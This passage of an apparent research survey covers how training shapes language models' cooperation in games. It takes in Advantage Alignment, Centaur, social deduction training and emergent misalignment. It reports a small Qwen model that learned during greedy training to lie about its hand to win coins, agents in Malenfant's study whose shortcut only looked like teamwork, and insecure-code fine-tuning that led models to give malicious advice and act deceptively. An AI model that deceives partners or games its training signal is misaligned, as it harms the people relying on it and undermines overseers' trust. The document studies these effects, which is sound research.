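In the privacy story, the ethics and the payoffs conflict. Suppose 100 new users are available each month. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and only 60 people sign up, 30 for each company. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because violating privacy wins a company 25 more users against a rival who respects it and 5 more against a rival who doesn't.

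The table shows the average cooperation percentage for six of the nine models, across both games. In the public goods game, cooperation is the share of its money a model contributes.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

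All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, by 8 to 48 percentage points. The exact wording mattered much less. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by an average of 1.8 points.

Most models cooperated most in the contract story, where only the partner would lose from cheating, and least in the privacy story, where outsiders would suffer. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two.

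A model that cooperates more in these stories may still be consistent. The payoffs count only the companies' users or profits, so a player who also cares about privacy has a reason to cooperate that the payoffs don't include. Researchers testing trained behaviour in a new story therefore have to specify beforehand whether the behaviour should change.

Tests of trained models have used few stories. Lore and colleagues' student model closed 18 per cent of the gap to its teacher in three new contexts, and Tennant and colleagues' models leaned only slightly in the trained direction when the story was about cleaning a flat. With so few stories, it is hard to separate the effect of training from the original model's reaction to a particular story.

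A model can also seem to ignore the game because of how it has to answer. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, gave three small untuned models 121 payoff tables covering the four basic games. When the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to reply with only a label, its cooperation looked almost random across the tables. When the prompt led it through the reasoning first, it cooperated less wherever defecting against a cooperator gave a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

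After a second model filtered out answers with faulty logic, Llama's pattern of choices closely resembled that of more than 500 people who had played the same games. Some of this improvement may come from the filter, because it removed answers that didn't fit the payoffs.

Lore and colleagues' student, which also gave only its choice, might likewise have distinguished the games and stories better if it had reasoned first.

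### A model trained on 160 experiments

A model trained on many more stories might cope better with a new one. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. *Nature* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the preprint.

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other topics. Binz and colleagues wrote out each experiment as text, with the instructions first, then what the participant saw and chose in each round. They trained low-rank adapters equal to 0.15 per cent of the model's parameters in a single pass over the data. The training loss counted only the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict behaviour rather than to write instructions.

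They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A coin flip between two options scores 0.69, while a model that gives the actual choice a probability of 60 per cent scores 0.51.

For participants whose data they had kept out of training, Centaur scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama model and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These were new people in familiar experiments. Three further tests changed the experiment itself:

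| What changed | Closest training data | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | the same task with spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Structure: a gambling task with three options | tasks with two options, or with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain: logic questions based on a law school test | probability and causal reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

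The first result is good evidence that training on choices can carry over to a new story, because the underlying task stayed the same and the original model did much worse. The second result involves a smaller change than it seems, because Centaur had already seen tasks with fewer than three options and tasks with more.

The third is the weakest. Questions on that law school test usually have five answer choices. If the experiment kept all five, a model that gave each the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Centaur's improvement over Llama might then come mostly from being less confident, much as some game-trained models in earlier sections scored better just by spreading their answers.

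Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted people well in six other experiments outside the training data, including economic games and moral decisions. But predicting people accurately doesn't make a model a cooperative player, because it includes predicting selfish choices by selfish people.

### Predictions without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether Centaur uses the description of the task at all. They took the four tasks that it predicted best and altered the text in three ways:

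1. They removed the instructions but kept the record of each round.
2. They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.
3. They removed everything except the participant's sequence of choices.

When the instructions were missing or false, Centaur still predicted better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, and better than the original Llama model on two. When everything but the choices was removed, it beat the psychologists' models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate choices.

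However, Centaur's predictions were significantly worse with every altered version than with the original text. It therefore used at least some of the information the changes removed, and saying that it answers the same way whatever the instructions are overstates the result.

The record of each round also contains much of the information about the task. One example includes the number of points a different choice would have earned. Only the third alteration removes this information, and even then a person's past choices are a good guide to their next one. The result suggests that people's choices in some of these tasks are easy to predict without understanding the task, which is a problem for the benchmark as well as the model.

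The false instruction is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood it to answer J every time. But Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the record showed them pressing other keys despite the instruction, so a good prediction would be that they would keep ignoring it. A fairer test would use two real versions of an experiment, such as one that pays people for a high score and one that pays them for a low score, and check whether the model's predictions change in the same way as people's choices.

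Liu and Ding didn't repeat the three tests with changed experiments, so their results don't directly overturn the findings from those tests. But they suggest another explanation for the first finding. If Centaur had learned that people tend to stay with an option that has just been rewarded, that rule would work equally well with spaceships and magic carpets, because it doesn't depend on the story.

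The researchers behind Centaur did not answer Live Science's questions before the news site published its report on the dispute, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In the report, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, partly defends Centaur. He points out that the critics tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the full text, but he thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof.

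*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for a careful examination of the training data before drawing conclusions from Centaur's performance. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Centaur could recall far more digits and react faster than humans can.

A more controlled experiment, in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), shows how a shortcut can look like good teamwork. In the game, two agents each choose among several options. The options' values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. An agent can't check its own options, but it can pay to inspect its partner's and post a warning. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, until the team scored well, without changing the model's parameters.

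The pair's success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which agents paid to inspect fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the training cases, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without any help. With the story, rules and partner unchanged, success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke this link and to 0 when he made the lowest-value option the unsafe one.

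He then developed a method that trains on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so the agents have to inspect to find out which option is unsafe. The resulting prompts kept the agents inspecting under all three arrangements, although some smaller models still failed to use the warnings they received.

### Why one cooperation rate can't suit every partner

New partners are a different kind of change, because in a repeated game the right move can depend on what the partner has done. Suppose a game has ten rounds with the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. One partner is a reciprocator, who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other is an exploiter, who always defects. These are the average points per round for four ways to play:

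| Way to play | Cooperation with reciprocator / exploiter | Points with reciprocator | Points with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% / 100% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Cooperate 55 per cent of the time, at random | 55% / 55% | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Reciprocate | 100% / 10% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 0% / 0% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If the two partners are equally common, the second and third players both cooperate 55 per cent of the time overall. But the one that reciprocates earns more with either partner, because it directs its cooperation to the partner that returns it. A test that reports only the overall rate would not distinguish them.

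The cooperation rate also changes with the mix of partners. If nine out of ten partners are exploiters, the reciprocating player cooperates only 19 per cent of the time, even though its strategy hasn't changed.

A student can also appear to overshoot because it was tested with a different mix of partners from its teacher. Suppose a teacher that reciprocates cooperates 55 per cent of the time when tested with equal numbers of reciprocators and exploiters, while an untrained student cooperates 80 per cent of the time with everyone. Training makes the student a perfect copy of the teacher, but its test has nine exploiters for every reciprocator, so it cooperates only 19 per cent of the time. Its improvement score would be (19 − 80)/(55 − 80), or 2.44, which would indicate severe overcorrection even though the student had learned exactly the right strategy.

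Untuned models differ in how much they adapt to partners. Backmann and colleagues paired models with partners that always cooperated or always defected, and measured how often each model's move matched its partner's previous one. A model that ignored its partner would score 50 per cent on average, whatever its cooperation rate. In the moral stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.1 per cent and GPT-4o-mini only 52.7 per cent, even though GPT-4o-mini cooperated more overall.

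People also vary in how they play. In the human experiment that Cera Palatsi and colleagues used for comparison, players fell into five groups based on their choices across many one-round games. About 17 per cent always cooperated, 20 per cent went for the best possible outcome, 21 per cent avoided the worst one, 30 per cent tried to come out ahead of the other player, and 12 per cent had no clear strategy.

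In a Stag Hunt, the first two groups hunt the stag and the next two don't. If the last group chooses at random, about 43 per cent of partners hunt the stag. With R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 2, the stag is the better choice only if more than 60 per cent of partners hunt it, so a player should choose the hare. With T = 6 and S = 4, the threshold falls to 20 per cent and the stag is the better choice. If a model trained only with copies of itself, all of which hunt the stag, its training would not reward it for distinguishing these two cases.

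### Training with the partner's gains in view

In a November 2025 study, Piche and colleagues tried to train models that cooperate with cooperative partners and resist greedy ones. They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. The prompts called the actions A and B and never named the game.

In the other two games, players divide items. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. They propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If the proposals add up to more than is available, each player receives a share in proportion to what they asked for.

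In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before proposing a split. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the winner, the pair earns 100 points per round, an average of 50 each. If both demand everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

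Standard reward training made the models greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started out more cooperative and then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then demanded all the coins.

Greedy training could also make a model deceptive. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. They kept the larger model's parameters fixed and set it to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began earning more at the large one's expense. In some rounds, the small model held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and asked for most of the coins, and the large model accepted this. GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, also accepted this false claim, though in a single training run.

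Advantage Alignment changes how training judges each move:

1. The model plays several complete games that start from the same random draws, so differences in payoff come from the players' choices.
2. For each round, the program adds up what each player earned from then on, with later rounds counting a little less. It subtracts the average from the other games in the group. The result is the player's advantage, which is positive if the game went better than usual from that round on.
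3. Standard training makes a move more likely if the model's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which multiplies the partner's advantage in this round by the sum of the model's own advantages in earlier rounds.
4. Training then makes the move more or less likely according to the total.

If A is the model's advantage, B is the partner's, and t is the current round, then

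credit for round t = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Here β sets the strength of the new term, and γ, which is below 1, gives older rounds less weight. Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −0.5 for the model and +2 for its partner. If the model's advantage in the first round was +1, the new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9, or 0.81. The total credit is 0.31, so training encourages cooperation even though the model's own advantage from it is negative. If the first round went badly, with an advantage of −1, the new term becomes −0.81 and the total −1.31, so training discourages cooperation. Over many games, the model learns to reward partners who treat it well and punish those who treat it badly.

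The program needs the partner's payoffs during training, but the finished model doesn't. In half the training games, the partner was an earlier version of the model.

The table gives average points per round in the two dividing games. In each pair of numbers, the first is the score of the player named first. "Aligned" means trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
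|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Aligned and aligned | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned and cooperative | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Aligned and greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

Pairs of aligned players scored much higher than pairs of greedy players, and a greedy player could score only slightly more than an aligned partner. In one set of three Prisoner's Dilemma runs, aligned players averaged 2.96 points with each other, where full cooperation earns 3. Against a player who always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too.

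The trained models were sometimes unfair to generous partners. In Split No-Comm, they took about 31 more points per round than a partner who always cooperated. A player who simply reciprocated would have had no reason to do that, so some greedy behaviour remained after training.

Resisting a greedy partner also lowers the pair's combined score. In Split No-Comm, an aligned player and a greedy one earn 168.5 points together, while a cooperative player and a greedy one earn 210. A trainer who looked only at the combined score would prefer the model that lets itself be exploited. The case for punishing greedy partners depends on whether they change their behaviour in response.

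Piche and colleagues tested this by training a new selfish model against a fixed aligned one. The new model could not find a way to exploit the aligned model and learned to cooperate instead. The test is demanding because a learning opponent can search for weaknesses that a player with a fixed strategy would never find.

The added term produced the cooperation. Without it, every run ended in greedy play, with average payoffs of 1.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 83.5 in Split No-Comm and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, models trained only against their current selves also ended up greedy, so variety among partners mattered there too.

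The method did not work in every run. In each dividing game, two of eight runs ended with the same payoffs as greedy play, and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

The partners in these tests were partly new. The aligned models had trained with current and earlier copies of themselves, and then met players with fixed strategies, models trained by other methods and a model that was still learning. Piche and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same game, so a model that had learned to reciprocate in the Prisoner's Dilemma might still demand every coin in Trust-and-Split.

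### Hidden roles and unfamiliar opponents

In social deduction games, players don't know who their partners are. In Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In Avalon, two secret teams vote on who should go on a series of missions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards using such games.

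Initial training in six games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, rarely produced lasting improvement. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. Progress was clearest in Secret Hitler, where the average reward ended at about 0.63. Elections and policy votes in that game give players firmer evidence about the hidden teams.

Wins and losses are a poor guide to which moves were good, because a player can reason well and still lose through a teammate's mistake. Zhang and colleagues' results in Avalon support this explanation. They trained four roles separately on wins and losses, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin can win at the end by correctly identifying which player is Merlin, so its result depends heavily on one inference. It also learned to say very little during the missions and save its effort for the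 final guess.

Rewards for specific skills worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for identifying hidden roles from a transcript, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon and from 46 to 65 per cent in Werewolf. Rewards for changing other players' votes also worked, but less consistently. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of the game, they improved models' ability to steer votes towards a chosen player by 2 to 29 per cent, depending on the model.

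Persuading a group helps only if the speaker is also right about whom to vote out. With no additional training, prompting a small Qwen3 model to plan how to influence others lowered its side's win rate in Werewolf from 21 to 12 per cent. When the prompt also made it state whom it suspected, the rate rose to 34 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the rewards for both skills in complete games. One model played every member of a side, and winning was not part of the main reward. The win rate still rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent in the nine-player game.

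The trained model was tested against new opponents in nine-player Werewolf. It played the villagers against nine different models as wolves, with 100 games against each, and won between 72 and 96 per cent of games depending on the opponent. The untrained model did not play these opponents, but its win rate of about 10 per cent at the start of training suggests that most of the improvement is real. Seven of the nine opponents came from the Qwen family. The lowest win rate was against one of the other two, Kimi K2.5.

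Only the opponents were unfamiliar. The game, its rules and the mix of roles stayed the same, and all the villagers were copies of one model. When the villagers followed each other's suggestions, they may have been relying on habits that only copies share, so the test doesn't show whether the trained model could work with an unfamiliar villager. The Concordia contest, described in a later section, was designed to measure cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

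People rated some of the games but did not play in them. The untrained and trained models each received 89 ratings, and average overall quality rose from 1.43 out of 5 before training to 2.52 after. The average rating for how human the play seemed rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance. The paper attributes the ratings to invited human participants, but it also describes a check for cases where the evaluator and the wolves were the same language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so some of the ratings may have come from a model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success against other language models doesn't establish success with people, who may read confidence and deception differently.

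## Can training on a narrow task change behaviour outside it?

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to be moral, using only a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. They then tested both copies in two other games, in dilemmas about self-driving cars, and in a market where two firms set prices.

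### A selfish model and a moral model

Both copies learned from the same formula, with a different weight κ:

utility = (1 − κ) × E(x, y) + κ × E(x, x)

E(x, y) is the expected number of points for a player who uses strategy x when the other player uses strategy y. E(x, x) is what the player would get if the other player also used x, which reflects Kant's idea that you should act as you would want everyone to act. The selfish player has κ = 0 and the moral player has κ = 0.5.

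Each copy trained on 400 examples, which varied the payoffs and gave worked reasoning and the best strategy. The examples assumed that other players behave as people did in an earlier experiment, cooperating 33 per cent of the time when they move first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. With R = 81, S = 34, T = 90 and P = 38, a selfish first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates, whereas a selfish second mover always defects.

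In the trust game, the first player can invest, and the second player then either shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and rejecting it leaves both players with 10. The table gives the share of answers in per cent, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game:

| Decision | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish model | Moral model |
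|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate first | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust game: invest | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: share the proceeds | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 92 | 56 | 49 |

Training made the selfish model defect as second mover. When GPT-4o was only told to be self-interested, it still cooperated almost every time after its partner had cooperated.

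The selfish model's first moves fit the theory less well. Under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the best choice in only one of the six test games, yet the model cooperated first every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was best. A selfish second mover always defects, so every correct full answer in training was one of two, and a model could do well by memorising the more common one.

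Sharing the proceeds in the trust game is almost the same decision as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma after the other player has cooperated, because the player again chooses between R and T. The selfish model never chose R in the Prisoner's Dilemma but shared in 55 per cent of trust games. It also shared more often when keeping everything was worth 90 points (77 per cent) than when it was worth 80 (33 per cent), whereas a selfish player should share less as the payoff for keeping everything rises. Another version, trained without cues about the agent's identity, shared only 9 per cent of the time.

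The selfish model always proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game. This is consistent with selfishness, because the model predicted that other players would accept at most half of unequal offers, and at that rate an equal split earns more. The prediction was too low for people, since participants in the original experiment accepted each unequal offer at least 81 per cent of the time. A well-informed selfish player would therefore always have proposed an unequal split.

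The model accepted every offer of 40 points but rejected every offer of 15, even though rejecting left it with 10. No belief about other players can justify those rejections. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 54 per cent of the 15-point offers, so training moved it away from the theory. The moral model also departed from its theory. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player in this game proposes an unequal split and accepts any offer, but their model always proposed an equal split and rejected about half of the unequal offers.

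The moral model did respond to payoffs in the training game. In one test, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while a lone defector got 90 and the cooperator 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50 points, more than from mutual cooperation, so the formula favours that one-sided outcome. In this test, the model cooperated after the other player's cooperation only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent in the other five tests, so it had not only learned to cooperate.

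### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then asked the models to imagine riding in a self-driving car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The models rated how willing they would be to buy each kind of car, from 0 to 100:

| Car and fellow passenger | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish model | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 |
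| Protects its passengers, family member | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects its passengers, co-worker | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish model's drop from 88 to 20 as a self-interested response to higher personal stakes. But the buyer is a passenger in both cases, so a selfish buyer should want the protective car, and this model hardly ever preferred it.

The spread of the model's answers suggests a different effect of training, a tendency to give all-or-nothing answers. The answers averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 40.1, which is what 200 answers would have if a fifth were 100 and the rest were 0. This tendency may have carried over from the training answers, which were all ones and zeros.

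In the pricing test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The Nash equilibrium price for selfish firms is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. These are the average prices from the last 20 rounds of three runs:

| Emphasis of the prompt | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish model | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
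| Undercutting the rival | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues consider the moral model's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula implies that such preferences would raise prices. The formula includes only the firm's own profit, and if both firms always charged the same price, each would earn the most at the monopoly price. With κ = 0.5, the equilibrium price is about 1.71, well above the selfish price. The moral model may have learned something closer to the everyday idea of a fair seller, but three runs are weak evidence for that.

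Both trained models charged less than untrained GPT-4o, so part of the effect may come from training on worked payoff calculations of any kind. Lu and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on 400 game examples made GPT-4o better at resisting prompts designed to get around its safety training. Without a copy of GPT-4o trained on similar calculations but no particular preference, we can't tell whether the preferences caused either change.

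### Do models trained to reason become free-riders?

Conversely, general training could affect how a model plays games. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, often with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and coding. Lu and colleagues tested two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, without training them further. Both played more selfishly than the model the researchers had trained to be selfish. They cooperated in at most 2 per cent of first moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, kept the proceeds in the trust game, and accepted every unequal offer.

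Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models in a one-round public goods game. Each of the four players contributes everything or nothing, and the pot doubles. The table gives contributions in 100 trials:

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
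| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning off and on, and it shows the smallest drop. The other rows compare different models, which may differ in many ways besides reasoning training.

Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps, which lowered its contribution rate from 96 to 33 per cent. Since the model's parameters did not change, this shows an effect of reasoning before answering, not of training. The content of the steps may also have affected the result. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

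In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special reasoning training, contributed 18.7. Each of the five reasoning set-ups contributed less than any of the four ordinary models.

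However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, so the trend is uncertain, but it goes against the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

Results from newer models make a general link between reasoning and selfishness even less likely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its reasoning ability did. The standard and thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 both cooperated about 39 or 40 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in its standard version and 26.5 per cent in its thinking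 version.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three recent reasoning models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones. They always cooperated in Harmony, a game in which cooperating is in a player's own interest. This looks more like choosing partners carefully than like general free-riding. But some reasoning models treat cooperation as something to bargain over even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied collaboration under that condition and found 373 uses of words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" in the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3.

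### The same models before and after training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of training. It compares three stages of seven families of open models: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the previous two rounds or the previous 40.

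The middle columns of the table give contributions in a public goods game with 40 visible rounds, in per cent. The last column averages six games and gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when models saw 40 rounds instead of two:

| Stage | Contributing returns 80% | Contributing returns 40% | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | 57 | −1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 34 | −8 |
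| After preference or reward training | 42 | 31 | −11 |

Most of the fall in cooperation had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Part of the fall may have happened because the trained models responded more to the payoffs. The base models contributed nearly the same amount regardless of the return, while the trained models contributed less when contributing cost them more. If the base models chose partly at random, a lower contribution rate need not mean that training made them care less about others.

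In a single-round public goods game, the models with preference or reward training contributed 8.6 points more than those with only supervised fine-tuning, but over 200 rounds with a long history, they contributed 0.8 points less. A test with only one decision would have missed this change. Liu and colleagues suggest that when one model stops cooperating after a defection, its partner does the same, and neither readily starts again.

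This decline can happen without reasoning at answer time. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered without explicit reasoning, and its cooperation in one social dilemma fell from 99 per cent when it could see one round to 25 per cent when it could see 80.

Comparing stages measures the combined effect of all the later training, which usually includes far more than reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to train copies of one model on mathematics problems alone, with and without rewards for correct reasoning, and compare how the copies play.

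### From insecure code to harmful advice

The best-documented case of narrow training with broad effects involves coding rather than games. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws the user had not asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

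The controls make the finding more convincing. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on insecure code also did not show it when the prompts presented the code as being for education. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that writes it, since the same flawed code is helpful when written for a class but not when slipped to an unsuspecting user.

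*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. It can arise from a low-rank adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Such an adapter adds a single fixed pattern to the output of each matrix it modifies, and the input determines only how strongly. A complicated set of new rules would be hard to fit into such a small change, which suggests the model already had much of what it needed for the broader behaviour.

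### Why a broad trait can be easier to learn

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes it. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being deceptive. Moving the activations along the direction makes the trait stronger or weaker:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

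*Follow the Gradient* reports that a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that models given different kinds of misaligned training converged on a shared direction for general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues argue that this broad solution fits the training data better and is more stable than a rule that applies only to the training task.

A small example shows how training on one game could produce a broad change. Suppose training has to raise the log-odds of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 4. The model has two internal features that can do this. One is active only in that game, with strength 1. The other represents selfishness in general and is active in every prompt, with strength m. Each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to its strength, and the effect on the answer is the weight times the strength. The general feature therefore provides m²/(m² + 1)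 of the total change. If the model defected half the time in other games before training, it would now defect this often:

| Strength of the general feature | Share of the change it provides | Defection in other games |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 97% |

In all three cases, the model defects equally often in the game it was trained on. Nothing in the training data favours the narrow solution, so the outcome depends on which features were already strong. Adding examples from other games in which the model should answer as before would force it to rely on the feature for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Real models have many more features, and these change during training, so the numbers are only an illustration.

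Persona vectors are directions of this kind for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. They can then use it to monitor a model, or to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has strengthened.

Researchers can also keep the model from acquiring the trait by adding the vector during fine-tuning. If the added vector already makes the activations fit the training examples, the parameters don't have to change in that direction. When researchers remove the vector after training, the model should keep more of its old personality. If this works, it supports the idea that the unwanted trait spreads through that direction.

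*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the alignment a model gained in earlier training. It looks for this erosion by comparing the base, instruction-tuned and misaligned versions of one Qwen coding model. The erosion would have to depend on the content of the training, since neither secure code nor educational insecure code had the same effect.

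A single direction for misalignment also can't easily explain why models go wrong in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give directly harmful recommendations. It describes the cause as unresolved, because the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful training set with a similar harmless one.

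### Could the same thing happen in games?

Lu and colleagues' selfish model is poor evidence for a broad selfish trait. Such a trait should have made it keep the proceeds in the trust game, accept 15 points over 10, and want a car that protects its passengers. The moral model's low prices are better evidence of a broad trait, because the formula it was trained on recommends higher prices. Tennant and colleagues' models made the same choices in prompts without payoffs, which could be due to a trait or to the labels.

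An experiment could distinguish these explanations by measuring the model's activations. Researchers would first extract a direction for selfishness from ordinary conversations, for example by subtracting the average activations in generous answers from those in selfish ones. They would then train some copies of the model to play selfishly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with random action labels, and control copies on the same prompts with randomly chosen answers. If a broad trait is responsible, the selfish copies' activations should move further along this direction than the controls' do, even in conversations that don't mention games.

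A shift along the direction might still be a side effect, so the researchers would also need to subtract the direction and test the model again. If the model then behaves normally in other tasks but its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mostly unchanged, the changed behaviour probably spread through a general trait. If subtracting the direction doesn't change its behaviour in other tasks either, the model more likely learned a habit that those tasks happen to trigger, or a trait that this direction doesn't capture.

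## How should a test of generalisation be built?

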